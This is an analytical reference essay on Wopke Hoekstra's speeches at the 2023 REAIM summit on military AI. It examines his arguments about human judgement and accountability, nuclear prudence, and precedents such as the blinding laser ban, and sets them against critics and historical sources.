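# Wopke Hoekstra's speeches at the 2023 REAIM summit on military AI

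## The summit and Hoekstra's three speeches

The Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was the first international summit on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands held it in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with the Republic of Korea as co-host, and further summits followed in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). Wopke Hoekstra, then minister of foreign affairs, and Kajsa Ollongren, then minister of defence, hosted it for the Netherlands. Hoekstra gave three speeches: an opening address to the whole summit and, the next day, a speech to fellow ministers at a round table and a closing speech. Throughout, he argued that governments could still agree on rules for military AI before the technology overtook them, but that they had little time left.

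The summit's official aims were modest. According to the Dutch government's *About REAIM 2023*, the hosts wanted to move military AI up the political agenda, involve a wide range of groups in the next steps, and spread knowledge.

### From a motion in parliament to a summit

The summit goes back to a parliamentary motion that had a much larger aim. In April 2019, eight members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, warned that new technology would bring weapons that are cheap and easy to make yet able to kill on an unprecedented scale. *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019) called on the government to push for a treaty or other binding international rules on these potential weapons of mass destruction. It did not mention AI or a conference.

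Stef Blok, the foreign minister at the time, replied in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), that existing international law was enough for now, that new technologies were too varied for one general treaty, and that extra rules might hinder useful civilian work. In October 2021 a later foreign minister, Ben Knapen, responded to the motion with a plan for a conference on new technology and arms control (agreements between states that ban or limit weapons, or restrict their use), focused on AI. His letter is the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021). The motion had demanded binding rules on weapons of mass destruction, but Knapen wanted to start a conversation about AI and take a step towards international norms within existing law. In an internal note of April 2023, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's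 *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), foreign ministry officials treated the summit as having carried out the motion.

Hoekstra announced the plan at the UN General Assembly in September 2022. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence*, he warned that "we will regret it later" if states did not agree on frameworks now. Hoekstra and Ollongren told parliament in a letter of 26 January 2023, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), that the Dutch had approached South Korea about co-hosting and found it willing. South Korea had agreed to co-host by 1 December 2022 at the latest, when the Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022) presented the summit as a joint undertaking.

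AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) reported a week before the summit that the organisers had left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. The war had also raised doubts about whether to hold the summit. Hoekstra told members of parliament in October 2022 that his ministry had wondered whether anyone would still be interested, and had concluded that a time of war and nuclear threats was the right time to address military AI.

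### Military AI is wider than autonomous weapons

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, including programs that sort drone footage for an intelligence officer and software that helps a commander compare plans. Autonomous weapon systems are a much narrower category of weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. This is a working definition, since states have never agreed on one.

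The line is hard to draw in practice. Ollongren gave members of parliament the example of the Goalkeeper, a Dutch defensive gun system that can fire automatically at incoming threats but that she did not count as autonomous. People decide where to aim it and whether it may respond by itself, and they can stop it.

Before 2023, governments had mostly discussed autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than military AI. Those talks began in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. By 2019 the talks had produced eleven nonbinding guiding principles but no progress toward a ban, as Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* recounts.

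Several Dutch members of parliament therefore wanted to use the summit to start work on a treaty. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), the record of a committee debate on 5 October 2022, contains the fullest account of why Hoekstra refused. Salima Belhaj, of the liberal party D66, argued that the CCW had failed despite having had years to prove itself. Jasper van Dijk, of the Socialist Party, pointed out that Russia could veto any rules there. Hoekstra replied that a ban makes sense only if practically every state joins it and others can check that they comply. He said those states would eventually have to reach agreement at the UN. He added that the February conference would not come anywhere near half-solving the problem.

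Hoekstra and Ollongren had already ruled out taking decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW in a July 2022 letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022). They returned to the point after the summit in written answers to Hammelburg's questions (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The ministers wrote that all the great military powers belong to the CCW and that few states wanted to negotiate anywhere else. In the CCW talks, the Dutch aimed to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law and to regulate the rest. The most relevant law is international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought and protects those who are not fighting.

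This reasoning is consistent, since by Hoekstra's own test a meeting without Russia could not have produced a worthwhile ban. But it does not answer Belhaj's objection, because a forum that includes every great power and lets each of them block the outcome may never achieve anything. Hoekstra answered that the horrors of the war might, paradoxically, push states into talking, but he gave no reason to think this likely.

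### The speeches in outline

Hoekstra gave the opening address on Wednesday 15 February to the whole summit audience of officers, academics, campaigners and officials. In *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*, Hoekstra (2023) sought their help and asked them to begin with two basic questions, what AI is and who is responsible for its actions. His main claim was that the world had made rules on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons only after those weapons had done damage, but could make rules on AI before the damage occurred.

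On Thursday 16 February Hoekstra addressed a closed meeting of government representatives, many of them ministers. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table* (Hoekstra, 2023), he sought their political backing. He acknowledged that they knew less about AI than almost anyone else at the summit, calling them "laypeople" but also "dealmakers". He reminded them that states had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army fielded them, and claimed that with AI they were again in time to act.

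Hoekstra addressed the whole summit again in his closing speech, to report results and recruit more countries. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) presented the regulation of military AI as mostly a matter of managing risk, and therefore as different from traditional arms control. He still thought that "for the first time in history we are ahead of the future", though only just.

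### ChatGPT at both ends

Hoekstra began the opening address with three sentences saying that AI could "revolutionise the way wars are fought and won" but also brought serious risks, that preventing abuse would take international guidelines, and that it was "crucial that we take action now". He then revealed that ChatGPT, rather than he or his speechwriter, had written them "literally in a split second". OpenAI had launched the chatbot about two months before, as Rappler noted in its report on the coming summit.

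Hoekstra thought the stunt showed that AI worked faster than anyone in the room could write, speak or think. He thought it also showed "the potential of our combined wisdom", because ChatGPT had delivered "a combination of the thoughts, knowledge and expertise it was fed". That gave him hope that the experts in front of him could act together. Almost immediately, he also warned that AI might soon exceed their combined knowledge.

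He was right about speed in the narrow sense that a chatbot produces three sentences faster than a person can type them. Those sentences are not evidence of whether a military system can identify a target correctly or whether an officer has time to question its advice.

"Combined wisdom" is a more doubtful description. A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT learns from a vast body of human writing which words are likely to follow which, and further training steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful. Its output therefore draws on what many people have written, but the process doesn't weigh a general's view against a lawyer's to reach a joint judgement. The model produces text that suits the request. Hoekstra did not tell the audience what the request was, but anyone who asks for the opening of a minister's speech on military AI will very probably get a call for international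 guidelines. Someone who asked for a speech against such guidelines would probably have got that instead. The three sentences do show that the call for rules was already commonplace by early 2023, and they may also show that the opening of a diplomatic speech is easy to imitate.

The demonstration is even weaker as a reason for hope. ChatGPT could blend the words of people who disagree without any of them giving anything up, but the governments in The Hague could not reconcile their positions that way.

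Hoekstra closed the summit at the end of the second day with four lines of verse that ChatGPT had generated "one very last time", beginning "World leaders, hear our call, / Let's work together, lest we fall." The other two lines are an appeal to set standards for military AI. Earlier in the speech he had called poetry "an utterly human activity" and said that AI could write it, "as I said at the beginning". The published opening address contains no remark about poetry, so he may have improvised one or been thinking of another occasion.

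### What came out of the summit

The main result was the REAIM Call to Action, a statement in 25 points. The first sixteen are acknowledgements, including that AI will change military operations, that nobody can foresee all the consequences, that data need proper care, and that people must remain responsible for decisions. Another is that countries risk a military disadvantage if they adopt AI too late, and unintended harm if they adopt it too early, without enough testing. The remaining nine points make up the call itself. In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action*, the governments "invite" states to draw up national strategies and principles, "encourage" them to share good practice, "support" research, and "call on" companies to promote responsible use.

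The Call is not binding, and it contains no prohibition, deadline or means of checking what a country does after endorsing it. The word "weapon" does not appear in it, which fits the decision to leave autonomous weapons to the CCW. Alexander Hammelburg, a D66 member of parliament, asked why the government had not aimed for a political commitment to a ban. The two ministers answered that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject's profile and contribute to stronger regulation in the long run. The United States presented its own declaration at the summit, with twelve guidelines that Just Security judged more specific and more ambitious than the Call.

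Hoekstra also announced a Global Commission, a body of experts that would advise on governing military AI. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the commission would raise awareness, clarify how to define AI in the military domain, and work out how to develop, manufacture and deploy such AI responsibly and under what conditions governance could be effective. The commission was still only a plan, and in his closing speech Hoekstra invited the audience to think about its structure. Park Jin, the South Korean foreign minister, announced that his country would host the second summit, as shown in the Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023).

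Accounts of the summit differ on how many people came. Hoekstra said 2,000 in both speeches on the second day. He and Ollongren gave the same round figure, with participants from more than 100 countries and 80 government delegations, in their letter of 23 June 2023 on the summit's results, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023). Some reports say 2,500, which also comes from the organisers. Gizmodo's *Over 2,500 people attended REAIM* reproduces a tweet of 17 February with that number from the summit's own account. The organisers may have included online participants or registrations in only one of the figures, but that is a guess. The lower figure is safer because the ministers gave it to parliament twice after the event.

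In the closing speech, Hoekstra put the number of endorsing countries at "more than 60". That was too high, whether he was relying on a provisional count or rounding up. The official list that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published has 57 entries, including both hosts and Palestine, and Just Security also counted 57 a month later. The ministers' "almost 60" in April and "more than 50" in June are both consistent with 57. Ynetnews repeated the "more than 60" figure in an article on Israel's decision not to endorse.

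The list of endorsing states includes China and the United States but not Russia or Ukraine. Since 80 states were at the round table, more than twenty must have taken part without endorsing the text, even though it was non-binding. India, Brazil and South Africa were among them.

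## Military AI's promise, its dangers and human responsibility

Hoekstra's main example in his opening address was a missile hitting an apartment building. He said AI could detect the impact "in a split second" and indicate where survivors might be. "Even more impressively", he said, AI could have intercepted the missile before it struck. He then warned that AI could also "destroy within seconds".

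Speed is both the promise and the danger of military AI, but a mistake is easier to correct in a rescue than in air defense. If software points rescuers to the wrong staircase, they lose time they badly need, but they can see that nobody is there and dig elsewhere. Nobody can undo a hit on the wrong aircraft. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members.

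People had already handed some split-second interception decisions to machines before the technology Hoekstra was praising, as the Goalkeeper gun shows. A former operator of Aegis, the US Navy's missile-defence system, described it as among the most autonomous American weapons before AI, in remarks published in 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AI may improve such systems.

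### Speed and nuclear prudence

Hoekstra moved directly from the missile to nuclear war. Over the past decades, he said, "only prudence has prevented nuclear escalation", and he asked how this would develop with technology that decides "faster than any of us can think". His implied argument is that prudence takes time, because somebody has to doubt the first report and look for confirmation, and that using AI in crises may eliminate that time.

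That could happen if a government lets a machine decide, or if it keeps the decision but rushes it for fear that an opponent's machines will act first. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association worries about the rushed decision. Kimball expects AI to shorten the time for human judgement and leave commanders choosing from options that an algorithm has drawn up. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own, a habit known as automation bias. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers have not agreed on what that means in practice.

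However, using AI does not necessarily mean that people must make decisions faster. The former Aegis operator objected that the phrase "machine speed" is misleading, because a military decision has many parts and AI may accelerate only some of them. Software that finds evidence about a target sooner could give an officer more time to consider it. Armed forces can choose whether to use the time that way, but an enemy's attack may leave them little choice.

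Hoekstra backed his warning with a line he credited to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google: without a shared idea of limits, "the compulsion to act first may overwhelm the need to act wisely". He quoted the words accurately but left out the third author, the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and stopped mid-sentence. In *The Age of AI*, Huttenlocher, Schmidt and Kissinger (2021) added that this had already happened in the early twentieth century, and ended the sentence with "if indeed humans participate in such decisions at all".

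The missing words matter because the passage refers to 1914 and also covers digital attacks. In 1914, the great powers' plans for rapid mobilisation helped turn an assassination into a world war. Armies felt compelled to act first long before computers existed. Nuclear weapons come up elsewhere in the chapter. A state that has no time to assess an incoming cyberattack may build a system that strikes back automatically, and its rival may then build one too. For crises in general, the book recommends ways of "maximizing decision time", a proposal Gardels singled out in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, his discussion of the book for Noema Magazine. That proposal would have served Hoekstra's argument better than the line he chose, because governments could carry it out.

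### Was it only prudence?

The best-known test of Hoekstra's first premise is a false alarm of September 1983. Soviet early-warning satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. In the popular version, which NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* retells, Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war. The story fits Hoekstra's argument closely, because a computer made an immediate error and a man took the time to doubt it. The satellites' designers had been proud that computers made the assessment.

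But at least three more levels of command stood between Petrov and a decision, and Soviet plans called for launching missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Someone higher up would very probably have recognised the mistake. Petrov's good sense and a slow procedure both helped protect the world that night, which strengthens the point about time but weakens the one about prudence.

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) examined thirteen episodes between 1962 and 2002 in which they judged that states had come close to using nuclear weapons. The episodes include Petrov's and two American false alarms, one in 1979, when warning staff mistook a training tape for a real attack, and one in 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip. They give much of the credit for avoiding nuclear use to individuals who used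 their own judgement, often against protocol, but conclude that luck also played a part.

Benoît Pelopidas, one of its authors, goes further, arguing that nuclear deterrence has so far failed safely because of luck, not wise choices, as Weiner (2023) summarises his view. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) observes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged this luck, while scholars have neglected it.

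Prudence and luck are hard to separate in a single case. An officer who doubts an alarm is prudent, but it is luck that he is on duty instead of a more obedient colleague. Either way, Hoekstra's "only" is too strong because it leaves out the fear of retaliation, which most defenders of nuclear deterrence would put first.

The correction doesn't make fast machines any safer. If the outcome depended partly on luck, the margin of safety was smaller than Hoekstra suggested. But the correction changes the remedy, because a person with only a few minutes and bad data may also need luck. Lewis and colleagues recommend allowing more time for decisions and involving more people in them.

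### Two basic questions

Hoekstra thought nobody could set common standards before answering his two "actually quite basic questions": what AI is and who is responsible for its actions.

Whether rules on military AI cover weapons that navies have used for decades depends on how AI is defined. At the round table the next day, Hoekstra called AI "no more than a code that by nature is neither good nor evil", which is also true of ordinary software. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, quotes a fuller definition of AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence". The Goalkeeper probably counts as AI on that definition, because tracking a target and deciding when to fire would otherwise take a gunner. If AI means only systems that learn from data,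 a gun that follows fixed rules does not count.

The Call to Action answers neither question. It does not define AI. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the endorsing states list "the lack of clarity with regards to liability" among the world's concerns. In point 6 they promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions", but they do not say which humans. If software marks a school as an ammunition depot and a crew fires on it, the programmer, the official who approved the software, the commander who ordered its use and the soldier who trusted it, among others, could be held responsible. In point 11 the states recognise that many people share in military decisions, but they conclude only that every stage deserves close attention.

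Hoekstra had said that states must first agree on a definition, but they could agree on a text without one because nothing in the Call depends on it. A prohibition or a duty to test would require a definition, since an army would have to know which of its systems the rule covered.

### Accountability, judgement and control

People who agree on who is responsible can still disagree about what that person has to do. Hoekstra and his government used the language of human responsibility for at least three different demands. Accountability means a person answers afterwards for what happened. Judgement means a person considers a particular use of force before it happens. Control means a person can direct and stop the system for as long as it is running.

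Accountability for an attack, judgment about its target and the ability to stop it do not always occur together. A commander answers for shells that a distant crew fired. An officer may weigh a target carefully and then launch a missile that nobody can recall. A sailor can be ready to switch off an automated Goalkeeper gun without having considered any of the objects it shoots at.

The closing speech is mostly about accountability. Hoekstra was worried about AI's potential "to think and act for humans", and answered that "we must take responsibility at all times", including for decisions about life and death. A government can take responsibility for a decision it has left to a machine, so this does not guarantee human control. He had made the same demand more plainly at the round table, where he asked ministers to make sure that "humans are held accountable".

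Hoekstra had asked for more a week earlier, on 9 February 2023, when he told journalists that humans, "regardless of all the flaws baked into our DNA", should be "part of the decision-making process", AFP reported. He was calling for human judgement, but in loose terms, since a person who approves a computer's suggestion in two seconds is also part of the process.

The Call to Action asks for accountability in point 6 and comes closer to asking for human control in point 12, where the states want "human oversight of the use of AI systems". They add that this means "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Readers could take this as a reason to build in more safeguards, because people cannot keep up, or as permission for less oversight when time is short. Courthouse News, an American legal news service, took it as a caveat to the principle that humans decide.

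In their April 2023 answers to Hammelburg and colleagues, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the Dutch cabinet's core aim was to preserve human judgement in the use of weapons with autonomous features, so that armed forces could use them lawfully. Hammelburg had asked about meaningful human control, the demand that people keep real control over the use of force. Two Dutch advisory bodies had built their report on autonomous weapons around that term, but the ministers replied that states had not agreed on what it meant.

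That is true, but they did not show that states agree on "human judgement" either. The better argument for their wording is that international humanitarian law requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and somebody has to make that judgement. But that judgement can be made long before the weapon strikes, and a demand for control would also cover the time in between. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, made that stronger demand at the summit and called for a ban on fully automated weapons.

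### When nobody has time to decide

Hoekstra's own example shows a difficulty with requiring human judgement. Defenders may have only seconds to stop a missile heading for an apartment building. If a person must consider every use of force beforehand, the defence may come too late to save the people inside.

In the opening panel, General Onno Eichelsheim, then the Dutch chief of defence, distinguished between offensive and defensive uses of AI. The Times of India's *First global summit on AI in military makes strong case* (2023) quotes him as wanting a human in the loop "specifically in the offensive part". For defence against a fast enemy that uses AI, he said, "we must also know when the algorithm can take a decision". Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, was less specific. According to Courthouse News, he said that the human always has to make the decision, and then that "there are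 exceptions".

Eichelsheim's distinction explains the missile example. An attacker can usually choose when to act and so has time to think, while a defender often cannot, and the target here is a missile with nobody on board. Human judgement then comes earlier, when an officer decides where the system may fire, at what, and for how long. That officer can still be held accountable for those choices, but humans keep control only if somebody can notice a mistake and stop the system quickly enough.

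The problem is that "defence" covers many situations. The Patriot crew in 2003 was defending, and so is a unit that fires on soldiers approaching its trench. The passage Hoekstra quoted from *The Age of AI* is about a defensive system that launches its own counterattack. The missile is an easy case because the target is unmanned, the threat is plain and delay would be fatal. A rule built on those conditions would be narrower and safer than a general licence for algorithms to decide in defence.

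Taking more time does not guarantee judgement either. The DILEMA Project's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023) reports that a panel on the first day of the summit discussed how software that only advises commanders can erode human control. Commanders still formally make the decision, but the software has already selected the information they see.

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, asked Courthouse News, "How do you apportion legal accountability to machines? Is that even possible?" It is not possible in any useful sense, at least under present law, because a court cannot deter or punish a program. The answer to Hoekstra's question about who is responsible for AI's actions therefore has to be a human or a state. Holding an individual accountable can still be hard, since a war crime generally requires intent or something close to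 it, and a soldier who relied in good faith on faulty software may have had none. In that case, the state may still owe compensation even though no individual is guilty.

Naming one person in advance would formally close the gap, but it could be unfair. The former Aegis operator called this accountability "in the thin sense", because everyone knows whom to blame but nobody has made sure that person was prepared. Real control, on this view, takes training, regular exercises and engineers who work alongside military units. A state that won't pay for these in effect leaves the decision to the machine, whatever its written policy. The endorsing states accept in point 13 of the Call that soldiers should sufficiently understand the AI they use, but they set no standard for sufficient understanding.

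### Deciding without knowing

Hoekstra admitted that he and his colleagues lacked the knowledge to settle such matters themselves. At the round table he said that many ministers were "simply insufficiently familiar with the topic" and found it hard to picture the consequences. In the closing speech he told everyone that, of all those present, "we politicians know the least about AI". He said this made him uncomfortable but also gave him "a strong sense of urgency".

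Hoekstra thought it was risky to wait until AI was better understood, because armies were investing heavily in it in the meantime. Without that risk, a lack of understanding would be a reason to study AI before acting. His other reason for acting was about who has the right to decide. He said AI was "as political as it is technical" and that "if we leave AI to others, we are leaving our future to others".

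The second reason is the better one. An engineer can estimate how often an interceptor will mistake an airliner for a missile, but has no special authority to say how many such mistakes a country should accept to protect its cities. Eichelsheim and Callamard both knew far more about the use of force than most ministers in the room, but disagreed about how much of it to leave to an algorithm. Somebody with a mandate has to choose between their positions, and will need to understand the weapon well enough to know what the choice is.

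## The case for agreeing rules early, and the comparison with arms control

Hoekstra wanted politicians to decide about military AI, and to decide quickly. His case for speed is spread over the three speeches. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. States banned dum-dum bullets and biological and chemical weapons, and agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, only after these weapons had done harm.
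2. AI "has not been unleashed on the battlefield", so there is still time to do better.
3. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows that states can act before a weapon comes into use.
4. AI is only code, "neither good nor evil", so it calls for managing risks more than for traditional arms control.

Hoekstra concluded that states should agree on international rules now, within existing law, building on the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907.

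### Early bans and late ones

Dum-dum bullets and nuclear weapons both fit his account of the past. British troops in India had fired dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, before the 1899 conference banned them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, counts about 25 years from the first nuclear bombs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970.

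Poison gas does not fit. At the Hague Peace Conference, which Hoekstra held up as a model, states promised in the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration took effect on 4 September 1900, according to the Dutch treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*). German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, more than fourteen years later.

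The declaration failed partly because of its wording. It covered only projectiles, and at Ypres the Germans released gas from canisters and let the wind carry it. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, call the attack technically allowable for that reason, although a more general rule against poison, also from 1899, arguably forbade it. Both sides later fired gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. The declaration also lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined a war, and the United States, which had refused to sign, entered the First World War in 1917.

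People who write rules early have to guess how the technology will develop, and Lamberth and Scharre describe similar wrong guesses about bombers and submarines. The 1907 rules protected "undefended" cities, because their drafters did not foresee how badly air defences would cope with bombers. Maritime law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which left the submarine exposed to even a lightly armed crew.

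Other early bans have done better. Lamberth and Scharre list the bans on placing nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed as successes. They also include the ban on biological weapons, which Hoekstra had put among the late ones. Its record is mixed. States first outlawed germ warfare in 1925, before any army had used it on a large scale, but Japan, which had not ratified the ban, later used it in China.

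Hoekstra was therefore wrong to say in his closing speech that the world was ahead of the future "for the first time in history". He had contradicted this at the round table, where he praised the laser ban for coming in time. The record of arms control is a reason to agree rules early, but it does not guarantee that early rules will hold.

### Was there still time?

Hoekstra had also contradicted his claim about the battlefield. On 9 February 2023, six days before the opening address, he told journalists that AI "is being used in the war that Russia is waging against Ukraine", AFP reported.

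Alex Karp, the head of the American data company Palantir, said much the same at the summit. According to Gizmodo, he said Ukraine's use of AI to identify targets had moved the subject beyond a "highly erudite ethics discussion". Karp had a commercial interest in saying so, but he was also in a position to know, because by his account Ukraine was using Palantir's software for some of that targeting.

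Hoekstra may have used "unleashed" to mean the large-scale use of weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. AFP considered fully independent killing machines a distant prospect in 2023, so he would have been roughly right about those weapons. But the summit was about military AI as a whole, and armed forces were already using AI for reconnaissance, surveillance and analysis.

By 2026 the generous reading is also hard to defend. Some drones in Ukraine can follow and strike a target after jamming cuts off the pilot, and armies use software to sift sensor data and propose targets. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that more than 100 states pressed for a binding agreement that November, pointing to AI weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research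 and its Applications* (2025) describes rapid deployment of AI in weapons and command systems, and warns of unplanned escalation and of weapons that become unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings.

The use of AI on the battlefield makes rules more urgent but also harder to agree. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their own forces rely on it. Hoekstra could have used this point to argue for acting quickly, without claiming that AI had not yet reached the battlefield.

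### What the laser ban did

At the round table, Hoekstra said that states had stopped blinding lasers "before they were actually produced". The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions, or to transfer such weapons to anyone. However, it does not forbid making them. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), the Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck recounts that ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected because a ban would need inspections and there was no time to negotiate them.

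Manufacturers had already started producing blinding lasers on a small scale. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) listed at least five prototypes of American laser weapons. The United States had sent two of these to the Gulf War but did not use them. On 31 August 1995, six weeks before states adopted the protocol, the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes. Britain had put a laser on warships in the early 1980s. According to Doswald-Beck, it was the only blinding laser any state had deployed. Hoekstra was right that full-scale production had not begun, but "never saw the light of day" is an overstatement.

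The ban also took nine years. Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring such use of lasers illegal in 1986, when most governments thought these weapons were science fiction. In January 1995 the United States was still the only delegation to oppose any protocol. It changed its position that September, after pressure from campaigners and members of Congress. The definition of the banned weapon closely follows the Pentagon's new policy. The CCW's consensus rule did not block the ban, because the ban's main opponent had dropped its objection.

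The ban appears to have held, though there are some doubts about China. Its military newspaper wrote in 2015 of lasers for blinding targets at short range. VERA Files' *China outlaws of the sea* accuses China of breaking the protocol by firing a laser at a Philippine coast guard ship on 6 February 2023, nine days before Hoekstra's opening address. The charge is legally weak because the protocol concerns permanent blindness and armed conflict.

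In 2015, people debating autonomous weapons already disagreed about whether this success was a model for governing AI. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* held that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons raised many of the same concerns, including harm to civilians and the danger that cheap weapons would reach terrorists and repressive governments. Its best argument is that states had feared the ban would hamper other lasers, but armies went on guiding weapons with them and surgeons now use them to correct eyesight. Provided that the rule is narrow, this is a good answer to Stef Blok's worry in 2019 that extra rules would get in the way of civilian work.

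Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* with twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed, drawn from her own historical study and another by Sean Watts. It helps, for instance, if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, its effects are well understood, and others can identify violations. She found that many of the factors favoured the laser ban, but only one, active campaigners, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. An army that gave up blinding lasers could still dazzle its enemies temporarily, or kill them with a laser, which the protocol allows, but it has no substitute for a weapon that reacts faster than any human.

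Human Rights Watch conceded that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, could revolutionise war, but concluded that this made a ban more pressing. Crootof's argument is stronger, because the more a weapon could change war, the less willing its owners will be to give it up. She opposed a ban but still wanted rules, in the form of a new framework treaty on autonomous weapons to which states could add protocols on particular problems. She would therefore reject Hoekstra's example but go further than he did on binding law.

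Hoekstra's speech probably drew on the Human Rights Watch memorandum. He quoted three condemnations of the lasers from 1995, one of which called them "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity". All three appear in one sentence of the memorandum, which attributes them to Human Rights Watch itself, the UN Development Programme and a charity for blind people. The memorandum was written to win support for a ban on autonomous weapons, which Hoekstra had declined to pursue at the summit.

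### Risk management or arms control

After praising the laser ban, Hoekstra told the ministers that AI was so different that their efforts would have to be "very different from traditional arms control". This undercuts his example, because if arms control does not suit AI, an arms control success is poor evidence that states can govern AI in time. The laser ban also fails his own test for a ban, which is that others can check compliance, because the laser protocol contains no inspections.

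Lasers, like AI, are neither good nor evil, which is why the protocol covers only those designed to blind. Comparing blinding lasers with AI as a whole means comparing one use of a technology with an entire technology. It would be fairer to compare them with one use of AI, such as letting software order a nuclear launch.

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control tends to succeed when states find a weapon horrible and do not gain much from it. It also helps if the rule is clear, armed forces can follow it, others can verify that they do, and only a few states need to agree. Blinding lasers had horrible effects and little military value, and the rule against them was clear. Military AI as a whole meets almost none of these conditions. There is no settled definition of AI, many states and companies have it, and armies expect a great deal from it. Verification is especially hard because a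 drone looks the same from outside whichever software it runs, and a government could install a different version after inspectors leave.

Lamberth and Scharre still think some arms control is possible. Governments of the industrial age restricted particular products of industry, with mixed results, but never tried to ban industry itself. For AI, Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules about things that other states can observe. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI, and they could agree on how uncrewed armed ships should behave near other vessels. Hoekstra was right that a general ban on military AI would not work, but that does not rule out bans on particular uses.

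Risk management cannot replace such agreements. Testing and training reduce accidents, and a government can do both by itself. But a government that fears falling behind may cut its tests short, and it has little reason to hold back unless it believes its rivals will too. That takes an understanding between states, which Lamberth and Scharre would count as arms control even without a signed agreement.

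### A text that binds nobody

The Call to Action was meant to begin such an understanding. Jessica Dorsey, the Utrecht law scholar, thought it did the opposite. She objected in iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* that states could develop military AI as they saw fit "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and asked, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told Gizmodo that the Call was vague and set no real limits. Alexander Hammelburg, in his question to the ministers, pressed for strong regulation of AI in the defence industry and a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

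Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, made the more modest criticism that, even without a treaty, the Call could have urged governments to draw up national plans and the next summit could have reviewed their progress.

Support for the Call was also weaker than the list of endorsing states suggests. In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin reports complaints from governments that a small group of mainly Western states had drafted the text and circulated it very late. The organisers listed states as endorsing it unless they opted out.

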